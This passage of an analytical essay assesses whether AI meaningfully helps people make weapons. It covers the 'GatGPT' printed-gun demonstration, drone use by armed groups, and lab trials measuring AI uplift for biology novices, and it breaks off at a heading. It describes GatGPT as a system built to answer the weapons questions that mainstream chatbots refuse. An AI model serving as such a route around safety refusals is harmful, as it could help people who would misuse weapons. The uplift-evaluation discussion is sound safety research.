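The October demonstration is stronger evidence than the rocket because an outsider watched the device do what its maker said it would do. Wilson founded Defense Distributed, the Texas group behind the first 3D-printed handgun, and invited a journalist from The Verge to a test in Austin. Life.ru's *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), a Russian summary of the journalist's report, describes three attempts with live ammunition. The gun misfired on the first. Wilson checked it, and it fired on the second and third, though the third bullet passed above the target.

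Two shots in three attempts prove that the gun can fire but provide very little evidence of how reliably it fires. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. A shot at a range also doesn't show how long the gun would last or how safe it is for the person holding it.

Wilson's phrase "the first AI-made gun" overstates what the AI did. According to Life.ru, the team asked GatGPT for a new design based on an existing model, a person approved the proposal, and the system then helped work out the details. The gun is a single-shot pistol with a plastic body and some metal parts. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*, again drawing on The Verge, says it closely resembles the single-shot pistol that Wilson printed in 2013. The AI therefore produced a variation on a known kind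 of gun under the supervision of an experienced gun designer.

The Verge also showed the design to a firearms historian, whose criticisms are reported in Hawking (2026), *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*. The AI seemed to have started a trigger guard and left it unfinished "for no apparent reason", and the grip appeared to be upside down. Hawking compares the gun to AI-generated music, as an uncanny imitation of the real thing. The comparison is a little unfair, since the gun fired twice, but the historian's observations do suggest that the system had learned what guns tend to look like better than what their features are for.

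Wilson replies that the pistol itself is unimportant, telling The Verge that his team had made "not an AI-generated gun, but an AI that can generate guns". He predicts that a constant exchange between users and the AI could make new printed designs appear much faster. In *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds*, Landymore (2026) reports Wilson's claim that he made the gun through ordinary conversation with GatGPT and that anyone else could do the same. Landymore thinks the system might enable "even someone who doesn't know a clip from a magazine" to design a gun.

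That last claim is about novice uplift, which the demonstration did not test. The man in charge had been making printed guns for 13 years. He knew what to ask for, and he or a colleague could reject a bad proposal. A beginner could do neither. The host of The Reload's *The Weekly Reload Podcast* tried an early version of GatGPT and found that it had some of the same accuracy problems as other AI systems. Wilson said he hoped to improve it with the help of testers and better data. These mistakes are a bigger problem for a beginner, who may not notice them, than for an expert, who loses a few minutes.

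The demonstration isn't clear evidence of expert uplift either. Wilson hasn't published a comparison of how quickly or how well his team designs guns with and without GatGPT, so the only available comparison is with his own earlier work. In 2026 he used AI to make a single-shot printed pistol that fired, but he had already made one without AI in 2013.

GatGPT is new in kind, however, because it is a specialised system for people who want answers to the weapons questions that large AI companies train their general-purpose chatbots to refuse. Wilson, who built it, told The Reload that the restrictions on ChatGPT give GatGPT a potential edge. An assessment of what AI could do for a gunmaker therefore can't consider only the safeguards on the best-known chatbots. It is still unclear how good a specialised system has to be to beat a web search and a helpful forum.

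### What printed guns could already do

Wilson's first pistol got much the same reception as the rocket. Vella (2013), in *First completely 3D-printed gun shown*, described it as a proof of concept when Defense Distributed had released only images. A video of it firing followed three days later. According to Compact's *Cody Wilson's Deadly Gift*, a BBC crew filmed the shot in Austin, and Wilson put the plans online the next day. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within a few days. The State Department demanded that Wilson take them down, and a seven-year legal fight followed.

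Those downloads show considerable interest in the gun, but they are almost useless for estimating how many people armed themselves with it. Many of the people who clicked were presumably curious or making a political point, and nobody knows how many printed the gun or fired it. Compact judges that the pistol had "limited practical utility".

Printed guns then improved a great deal. By March 2026, seven months before Wilson's AI demonstration, Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026) was reporting that hobbyists' weapons were better and easier to make. Its reporter built a working, unregistered handgun in less than two hours and told readers that they could do the same. One reporter's experience doesn't show that, since readers differ in skill, patience and access to advice. Still, a journalist making a working gun that quickly is much better evidence that a weapon is within reach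 than anything the rocket offers.

The counterfactual baseline for GatGPT is high because finished, tested designs for printed guns already exist. A person who wants a printed gun doesn't need to design one, so AI has little room to help with design. It could still help at later stages by answering a beginner's questions when something goes wrong, but testing AI as a tutor would require a very different study from an expert's demonstration of a novel gun.

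More designs also don't necessarily mean more capability. If Wilson is right about the pace, hundreds of new designs for printed guns may appear each year, but a person who intends to shoot somebody needs only one that works.

There is less data on crime than headlines suggest, partly because sources define "ghost gun" differently. The term means a homemade gun without a serial number. *3D-printed ghost guns are a notorious blind spot* (Mangalam, 2026) uses it for printed guns in particular, while Landymore also applies it to guns assembled from commercial kits. Brewminate, a web magazine, cites the US Department of Justice for a 1,000% rise in homemade guns since 2017. This second-hand figure covers all homemade guns, so it can't show how many were printed or whether AI played a role. It also presumably includes only guns that police recovered, since nobody can count the ones that stay hidden.

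Individual cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. The killer of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, used a ghost gun, as Landymore notes. In September 2025 prosecutors charged a former National Guard soldier in Oklahoma with trying to supply 3D-printed weapons to someone he believed was receiving them for al-Qaeda, according to the Department of Justice's *Former National Guard Soldier Arrested and Charged* (2025). The charge does not establish his guilt, and the intended recipient may never have had any link to al-Qaeda. But the case shows that printed guns had drawn the attention of counterterrorism investigators a year before anyone presented one as the work of an AI.

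A printed gun appeals to most people who would misuse it because buying a factory-made gun leaves a record and may require a background check. Price is unlikely to be the attraction, at least in the United States, where factory-made handguns are not expensive. A cost comparison would therefore miss the legal barrier. Mangalam explains that investigators usually trace a gun through its serial number or the microscopic marks it leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, and that printed guns make this harder. Justin Wagner of Everytown, a gun-safety group, objected to GatGPT on similar grounds, telling The Verge that Wilson wants anyone to be able to own a gun "regardless of their background check status or legal eligibility".

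### Moral panic or real trend

Many hobbyists think the coverage of these weapons is more dangerous than the weapons themselves. "This is obviously a toy," a Tom's Hardware reader wrote about the rocket, adding that "it is exactly articles like this that cause fear in people and our legislators". The reader blamed this fear for state laws that would monitor 3D printers or require background checks for their owners.

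*Hacking The System In A Moral Panic* (List, 2026) makes the case at greater length. It criticizes HB2320, a Washington State bill that would make it a crime to print unregistered guns. The bill would also require printers sold in the state to check each job against a database of known firearms and refuse to print a match. List calls the bill "spectacularly ill-conceived" and doubts that anyone could implement it, given how printers and their software work. List argues that legislators with little technical background feel they must be seen to act, and that political journalists, who know no more about the technology, repeat received opinion instead of correcting them.

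This account of how bad technology laws get written is plausible, but it doesn't show that demonstrations like the rocket cause them. The Washington bill is about guns, and printed guns do work. The Tom's Hardware reader was complaining about laws that states were already considering, so the rocket can't have started them, though it may have helped their supporters. The same is true of the AI handgun, because New York governor Kathy Hochul was already clashing with Cody Wilson over printed guns at the start of September, well before the test in Austin (Knighton, 2026, *NY Governor Declares War on Defense Distributed's Cody Wilson*). The law has also moved in the other direction. Landymore reports that in August a federal judge struck down a Biden-era measure against ghost guns.

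List's stronger point is that a remedy can be unworkable even when the problem is real. If Wilson's prediction comes true, it will strengthen that point, because a database of known guns would be harder to keep current when new designs arrive faster. A legislator who expects AI to produce many new guns would need to explain how a list of old ones could stop them.

The opposite view is that people who dismiss prototypes have been wrong before. Ynetnews says many experts dismissed the 2013 pistol as a limited novelty. They were right about that pistol but wrong about where the technology was going, as Reason's reporter found out in under two hours. On this view, the first version of anything is bad, and a clumsy guided rocket should be judged by what later versions will be like in ten years.

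This is a good reason to keep watching, but one success doesn't show how often alarming prototypes become working weapons. People remember the 2013 pistol because printed guns improved, and they have forgotten the prototypes from the same year that led nowhere. Nobody has counted those failures. The improvement in printed guns also took 13 years and the work of many hobbyists, and a guided rocket may or may not attract a similar community.

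The trend is real for printed guns, and it supports the claim that some weapons are already within reach of people without special training. It also weakens the case that AI is responsible, since the guns became good before GatGPT designed one. That could change if Wilson's prediction is right. Someone could test it by counting the new designs that people other than their designers have built and fired each year, and seeing whether the number rises as AI tools spread.

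### Reading the next report

More stories like these two will follow. Readers can assess most of them by asking a few questions, as long as they treat a missing answer as "unknown", not as proof that the device fails.

- What did the device do in front of an independent witness, and in how many attempts? Without this there is no chance of success to divide by, and the price means little.
- What does the price cover? Parts for one prototype are a small share of what it took to make it.
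- Is the comparison with something that does the same job? If the job is still unproven, there is nothing to compare.
- Who built it, and has anyone with less skill repeated the result?
- What did AI contribute, and what could the same builder have done without it?

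## Low-cost drones and the argument that no new technology is needed

Drones provide the best support for the claim that cheap weapons are already within reach. Armies and armed groups have used small drones against real targets for about a decade, whereas the $96 rocket has no record of hitting anything. In an essay published in July, Choussat (2026), who researches military technology at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, argues that drones could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and that most of the technology for this already exists.

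### The argument

Choussat starts with the war in Ukraine, where $500 drones have offset the advantages of a much larger army and drone strikes account for 80% of casualties. Drones have had this effect even though 75% of some types never reach their targets, so better versions should be far more dangerous.

Most of these drones still have human pilots. Choussat says this is because battlefields are confusing, and software can't yet reliably tell enemies from friends or see through camouflage. Software for a weapon meant to kill civilians indiscriminately wouldn't need to make those distinctions, so its task would be much easier. Drones can already navigate buildings and track people, and Choussat thinks the only technical step left is to combine these abilities in a small, cheap device.

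Choussat also expects defences to leave much of any city uncovered, and export controls to fail because the parts are ordinary consumer goods. Choussat concludes that cheap drone swarms will eventually be available to everyone, whether that takes 5, 10 or 15 years.

A terrorist group that doesn't care whom it kills can use worse software than an army needs, so the fact that armies have better technology doesn't mean that terrorists must be years behind them.

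Choussat's claim about timing is less convincing. He writes in one place that the technology is ready or very nearly ready, and in another that an affordable version will exist within years if it doesn't already. Only the first would put the weapon within reach today. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, had already observed in a 2020 book that the parts were on sale, according to Hammes's *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (2020). Six years later, Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* found no clear evidence that ISIS, one of the most inventive users of drones, had adopted fully autonomous ones. ISIS may just prefer simpler drones that work, but the six-year gap suggests that building the weapon may take more than putting the parts together.

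### Checking the figures

The $500 price is about right for a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a common type that a pilot steers through a live video feed. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, price a commercial FPV drone at "several hundred dollars". Their study is about West Africa, so it confirms only the order of magnitude, and the price excludes the explosive. Other drones cost far more. Russia's Lancet, which destroys itself when it hits its target, costs $30,000 to $35,000, or 60 to 70 times as much, according to Ruzic (2026) in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. Choussat also gives $500 as the price of a module that lets an FPV drone finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot, so even this limited autonomy would roughly double the cost.

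Estimates also support the 80% figure, but only for the recent part of the war. A Latvian intelligence service attributes 70% to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The French Institute of International Relations estimates that the share rose from under 10% in 2022 to about 80% in 2025, according to The Public's *Reuters analytics*, so the average for the whole war must be well below 80%. Some estimates rest on little data. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, cites a figure of 70% for injuries from FPV attacks along Ukrainian highways, which comes from a single unnamed medical facility.

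The share of casualties caused by drones also doesn't show what each casualty cost. Ukraine made close to three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Its commander-in-chief, quoted by Euromaidan Press, put Russian losses that year at 416,550 killed and wounded. If drones caused 80% of those losses, Ukraine built about nine FPV drones for every Russian casualty, which at $500 each comes to some $4,500, not including the pilots' pay. This figure is very rough, because the casualty estimate comes from one side in the war, many drones attack vehicles or are never used, and other types of drone cause casualties too.

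Failure rates vary widely. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes a study by the British defence institute RUSI, which found that only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets even when they overwhelm or break through Russian air defences. Ruzic cites a hit rate of 77.7% for the Lancet drone, but that figure is Russia's own claim.

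### What an army has that a small group lacks

Armies can tolerate losing most of their drones because they have mass production, many operators and a large support system. Ukraine and Russia together made about five million FPV drones in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence counts 80,000 Russian soldiers in drone units and says Moscow plans to have 165,000 by the end of 2026, according to Forces News (2026). Ruzic describes a Ukrainian system in which charities raise money for particular needs within days, a programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks, and software developers work close to the units that use their products. Ruzic concludes that other countries' armed forces could copy parts of this system but could not reproduce the conditions behind it without a comparable war. A terrorist cell would find those conditions even harder to reproduce than a foreign army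 would.

An army also has its own supply of military explosives. Rebels in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, can partly make up for lacking one because military munitions are widely available there. In a peaceful country with strict controls on explosives, an attacker would face an obstacle that the price of the drone doesn't reflect.

Some of Ukraine's advantages are available to anyone, though. Factories mass-produce many of the parts for the consumer market, so a small group can buy one drone for roughly what an army pays. But the group would have much more trouble absorbing failures. If three in four drones fail independently, an army that launches 1,000 can expect about 250 to arrive, while a group that launches four has a 32% chance that none will arrive (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

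Choussat could fairly reply that drones fail so often in Ukraine because both armies have spent years learning to stop them, and that most cities have no such defences. Attacks by armed groups on poorly defended targets partly test this reply.

### What armed groups have done with drones

Armed drones have spread widely. ACLED, which compiles conflict data, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333, according to The Guardian. The ministry's 2025 count is more than double ACLED's, but both show a steep rise. Most of the targets were police, army patrols and rival armed groups.

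Some groups have gained a military advantage from drones. In 2017 ISIS flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving, according to Hammes. In Myanmar, resistance groups used adapted commercial drones and homemade ones against army bases. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key element in the resistance's unprecedented successes. The army then obtained Chinese and Russian support and deployed countermeasures, which reduced the resistance's advantage but did not remove it.

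Other groups have been slower to use drones as weapons. The Somali group al-Shabaab used drones to coordinate and film an assault in 2020 and has recruited engineers, but by October 2025 it had not used armed drones in an attack, according to Lawfare.

The Sahel and its neighbours have the most detailed record. Lyammouri and Milnes analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven African countries between September 2023 and July 2026, and found that counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten. They still describe the damage from the milestone attacks, in which a group first showed a new capability, as "often minimal", so something other than counter-drone defences must have limited most of the damage. This weakens the reply that drones would do far better against undefended targets, although the targets were mainly military positions and the attackers were not trying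 to kill as many civilians as possible.

A drone attack can require much more than buying the drones. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took 18 pilots, a wider team of about 54 people, 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. Preparations may have begun as early as July 2024. If each drone cost $500, a hypothetical price, the 25 drones would have cost $12,500. The practice drones would bring the total to $102,500, before any payment for the training hours. This was one of the few cases with a working defence, and a Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones. Satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

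Lyammouri and Milnes estimated the training figures from Ukrainian data, adjusting for local conditions such as heat, dust and recruits' experience with video games, so the true numbers could be quite different. They mainly conclude that these groups lack drones more than ability. The groups have demonstrated advanced techniques, but they would need their own industry or a state sponsor to use any of them in volume.

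Choussat partly agrees, writing that autonomous drones will probably be most useful to rogue states, and that terrorists might build them or acquire them through smuggling or state sponsorship. This is a serious worry about states and their clients, but it does not show that a small group could do the same with its own money. Choussat cites no case in which such a group has killed large numbers of people with drones.

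The trend supports Choussat's argument. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, the share of operators in the region with only basic skills fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, and a new technique can now spread between groups in as little as two months. Groups that lacked skill two years ago may soon have it. A basic armed drone is already within reach of an organised group with money, recruits and somewhere to train.

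### Which technologies violent groups adopt

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin uses a distinction between closed and open technological revolutions to explain why some weapons spread in this way and others don't. For most of the twentieth century, military and scientific elites could restrict major technologies such as nuclear weapons, which needed a lot of capital and which governments kept secret. In an open revolution, companies sell the technology to professionals, hobbyists and ordinary consumers. Small groups can then mobilise people, strike at a distance and combine complex systems, all of which once took a national army.

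The groups mostly don't invent anything. According to Hammes's review of the 2020 book, they look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective. It also helps if a weapon is useful in many settings, has symbolic power, works well with other new technologies and lends itself to unexpected uses. Air University Press adds, also from the book, that the technology is "no longer cutting-edge".

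Dynamite is Cronin's main historical example. Alfred Nobel developed it for civil engineering, and anarchists used it in hundreds of bombings. Of 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This suggests that supply mattered a great deal, as it seems to for drones in the Sahel. But factories, anarchists and their targets all tend to be near cities, so part of the pattern might have appeared even if supply had made no difference.

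The table applies the main criteria to three kinds of weapon. The entries on biology draw on Cronin's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* (2022), and the entries on past chemical and biological attacks draw on the record of groups such as Aum Shinrikyo.

| Criterion | Small drones | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes, in ordinary shops | Some industrial chemicals are, military agents are not | Tools increasingly are, dangerous agents much less so |
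| Cheap | Yes, for a single drone | Crude ones are; Aum's sarin plant reportedly cost $10 million | Basic tools are, a whole programme is not |
| Simple to use | Basic flying is, skilled attacks are not | No | No |
| Effective | Yes for armies, mixed for armed groups | They injure many more people than they kill | Rarely |
| No longer cutting-edge | Yes | Yes | Partly, as the field is changing fast |

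The argument that no new technology is needed fits drones best. It fits chemical weapons in part, since there have been crude attacks with industrial chemicals but very few with military agents. For biological weapons, Cronin finds that far more people now have access to the tools, but that amateurs lack the tacit knowledge to be a serious threat. Cronin also finds that turning an organism into a weapon and delivering it remain hard, and worries more about trained insiders, reckless experimenters and agents of hostile states, nearly all of whom would start with skills or backing that a novice lacks.

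*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) similarly argues that terrorists favour technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* calls terrorists "often capable adopters" of other people's inventions.

A weakness of the theory is that one of its criteria is "effective", which is much easier to judge after a weapon has spread than before. Even if the theory is right, it predicts that groups will adopt certain weapons, not that the weapons will cause mass casualties. In Cronin's account, these technologies empower small groups by helping them to mobilise people and extend their reach, even though states have better technology. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect many more drone attacks, but Choussat needs a further argument to show that some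 of them will kill thousands.

### Software in the weapon and advice to its maker

AI could contribute to a drone attack through software inside the drone that steers it or chooses its target, or through a chatbot that advises the person who builds it. Choussat's argument is about the software, as is Fishman's (2026) in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*. Fishman expects AI, together with better robotics and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence from a distance.

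Armies already use this kind of AI. Ruzic reports that a drone called the Bumblebee, which can complete the last part of an attack by itself, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions for Ukraine by spring 2025. The evidence that armed groups use it is much weaker. Broekaert and Clarke cite an earlier suggestion by Milnes and Lyammouri that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, might be using openly available AI models to modify its drones, but they think this needs more evidence. They expect ISIS's branches to adapt some open-source navigation tools but not to match what Ukraine has built.

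Software that flies the drone could remove the need for a practised pilot, which advice can't do. If self-flying drones became cheap and reliable, the rebels might no longer need most of the 8,600 training hours behind the Gao attack, though they would still have to obtain the drones.

The drone record is weak evidence about chatbots. ISIS flew its 70 missions in a day about five years before the release of ChatGPT, so groups didn't need a chatbot to use drones on a large scale. Attacks have increased since then, but the war in Ukraine has also shown the world what cheap drones can do, and counts of attacks can't separate its influence from that of chatbots. Chatbot safeguards also have no effect on targeting software that already runs on a drone. Better evidence on whether chatbots help people make weapons would come from experiments and from reports on groups such as Boko Haram in Nigeria,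 whose former members have described using chatbots.

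## Laboratory trials with untrained volunteers

Few randomised laboratory trials have tested how much AI helps beginners with biology, and most were very small or short. The main exception is a trial that Active Site, a US research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI made no significant difference to how many beginners completed the main tasks.

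### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some biology questions, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

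The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, so the group gave an unusually clear measure of what volunteers could do without AI. Four people in this group later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them any biology. The researchers told them what to achieve and left them to find out how. After a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid, they had three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A fifth task was to measure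 the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, so they could not choose a more striking measure after seeing the data. This protection is useful because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, whose members might prefer a reassuring result. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

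### What the volunteers achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

The results for single tasks look somewhat better for AI. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better, and the 95% interval is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

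| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell growing came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues also analyzed only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. In that group, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, and the P value was 0.025.

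That second figure needs some caution. Dropping the people who left partly breaks the random assignment, because having AI may have affected who stayed. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would still be 19% (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). But AI probably did help with growing cells, since the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four.

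AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, more of the AI group than of the other group had completed the step. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) But anybody who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI improved progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group fell behind only at the last step of assembling DNA, which produces the finished result.

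Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. For the core tasks in this trial, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than either no benefit or a large one.

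More than half of the internet group, who worked without AI, learned to grow human cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge that students usually pick up from a mentor. But only one person in fifteen in this group completed the core tasks, even though Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and the virus was a relatively easy one. These figures contradict any claim that ordinary people with a search engine can already do this sort of biology in a month.

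People who succeeded at one difficult task also tended to succeed at another. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus, and five of those nine also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 18% of the group as a whole. Simple models of weapon-making multiply the success rates for separate stages, which would have underestimated how many people finished.

### What the trial could have missed

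A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Active Site aimed for a high power of 90%. To work out how many people it needed, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Under those assumptions, about 75 people in each group would have been enough.

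The tasks were much harder than the pilot work had suggested. With only nine completions in the whole trial, one or two lucky people could change how the groups compared. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. Ten completions, about double the rate, would still have counted as "no significant difference".

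Hong and colleagues later calculated the trial's statistical power. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

In the main result, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the interval runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. By the usual standard, the trial rules out the 21.6-point improvement the researchers had planned for, as well as a tripling of the completion rate. It doesn't rule out a doubling, no effect, or a somewhat lower completion rate because of bad advice.

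The trial is strong evidence against the worry that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could double a small number of successes among many attempts, which would be an important increase.

A trial with 90% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group, by the standard formula, which is more than four times as many as Active Site had. Easier tasks would make effects easier to detect with the same number of people, but would be less like a real attacker's work. Counting completed steps, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem. But a person who gets further and then fails has still not made anything, so completing more steps is only indirect evidence about finished products.

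Averages can also obscure large effects on a few people. If a method of working with AI greatly helped one beginner in a hundred, a trial of this size could easily miss it, because there is a 46% chance that none of the 77 people in the AI group would be such a beginner (0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46).

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used chatbots more than any single website, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, better than text. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

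In a separate study of written biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the effect in the laboratory was small. One explanation is that the volunteers had access to the knowledge but lacked the practical skill to use it. The early figures for assembling DNA seemed to support this. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for that task, 56 requested the right ones by Hong and colleagues' count, but only 12 went on to succeed.

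Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged that reading. They reviewed the volunteers' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks with a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not have worked. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the earlier count implied.

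Much of the planning for this task happens on a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful, but the models often gave wrong advice that a beginner was unlikely to notice. This affects what the trial implies about the future, because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions.

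The recount allows a rough estimate of how much difference better advice might have made. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who arrived at a good plan were probably better at lab work too. Even with this improvement, at most 18% of the AI group could have completed all the core tasks, because only 14 people in the group produced the virus. But that would have been nearly three times the internet group's rate, a much more worrying result than the trial found.

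A lack of tacit knowledge is still part of the reason volunteers failed. More than half failed even with a workable plan, and nothing in the reanalysis shows that they would have succeeded with a newer model.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre best known for nuclear weapons. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five used the internet alone, and five also had o1, an OpenAI model. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

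On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had completed it. A chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the group without AI.

With only ten participants, the tripling of first-attempt successes from one to three is weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. With one success in the comparison group, the result would have been statistically significant only if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. The gap had also almost closed by the end of the trial.

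Participants also had help that an attacker working alone would not have. When they got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance so that each would get through as much of the procedure as possible. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people struggle, but it means the results don't show what either group could have done unaided. The researchers say only that their results are "consistent with" uplift in practical skill. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in a summary for the public, goes further and says that the findings show ways in which AI can uplift novices, but the numbers don't establish the size of the effect, or even that it exists.

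The pilot gave clearer evidence of how AI advice goes wrong. Volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Some also found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The text-only model used in the final version of the trial seemed to avoid the red-button problem, but its long answers slowed people down. A written test would be unlikely to reveal either problem, since both arise when a person is working with equipment. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, takes its title from the red-button episode and argues that treating uplift as a test score misses the part that matters most.

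The Los Alamos researchers concluded from their experience that aiming for statistical power in uplift studies makes no sense, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed record of what people do, what mistakes they make and where AI helps or misleads them. Larger trials could then provide material for cheaper tests that researchers could repeat on each new model.

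They are right that such records are valuable. The reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks found a cause of failure that the success rates didn't show. But variation between people is a reason to have more participants, and detailed records can't replace a comparison group. Active Site's trial had both, and the records were useful largely because there was a surprising result to explain.

The pilot's task was also too easy. Most people in the comparison group eventually completed it, which left little room for AI to improve the result. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its core tasks were so hard that hardly anybody in either group completed them. A good trial needs a task of intermediate difficulty, and both teams learned how difficult it is to find one in advance.

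### Would a real attacker get more help?

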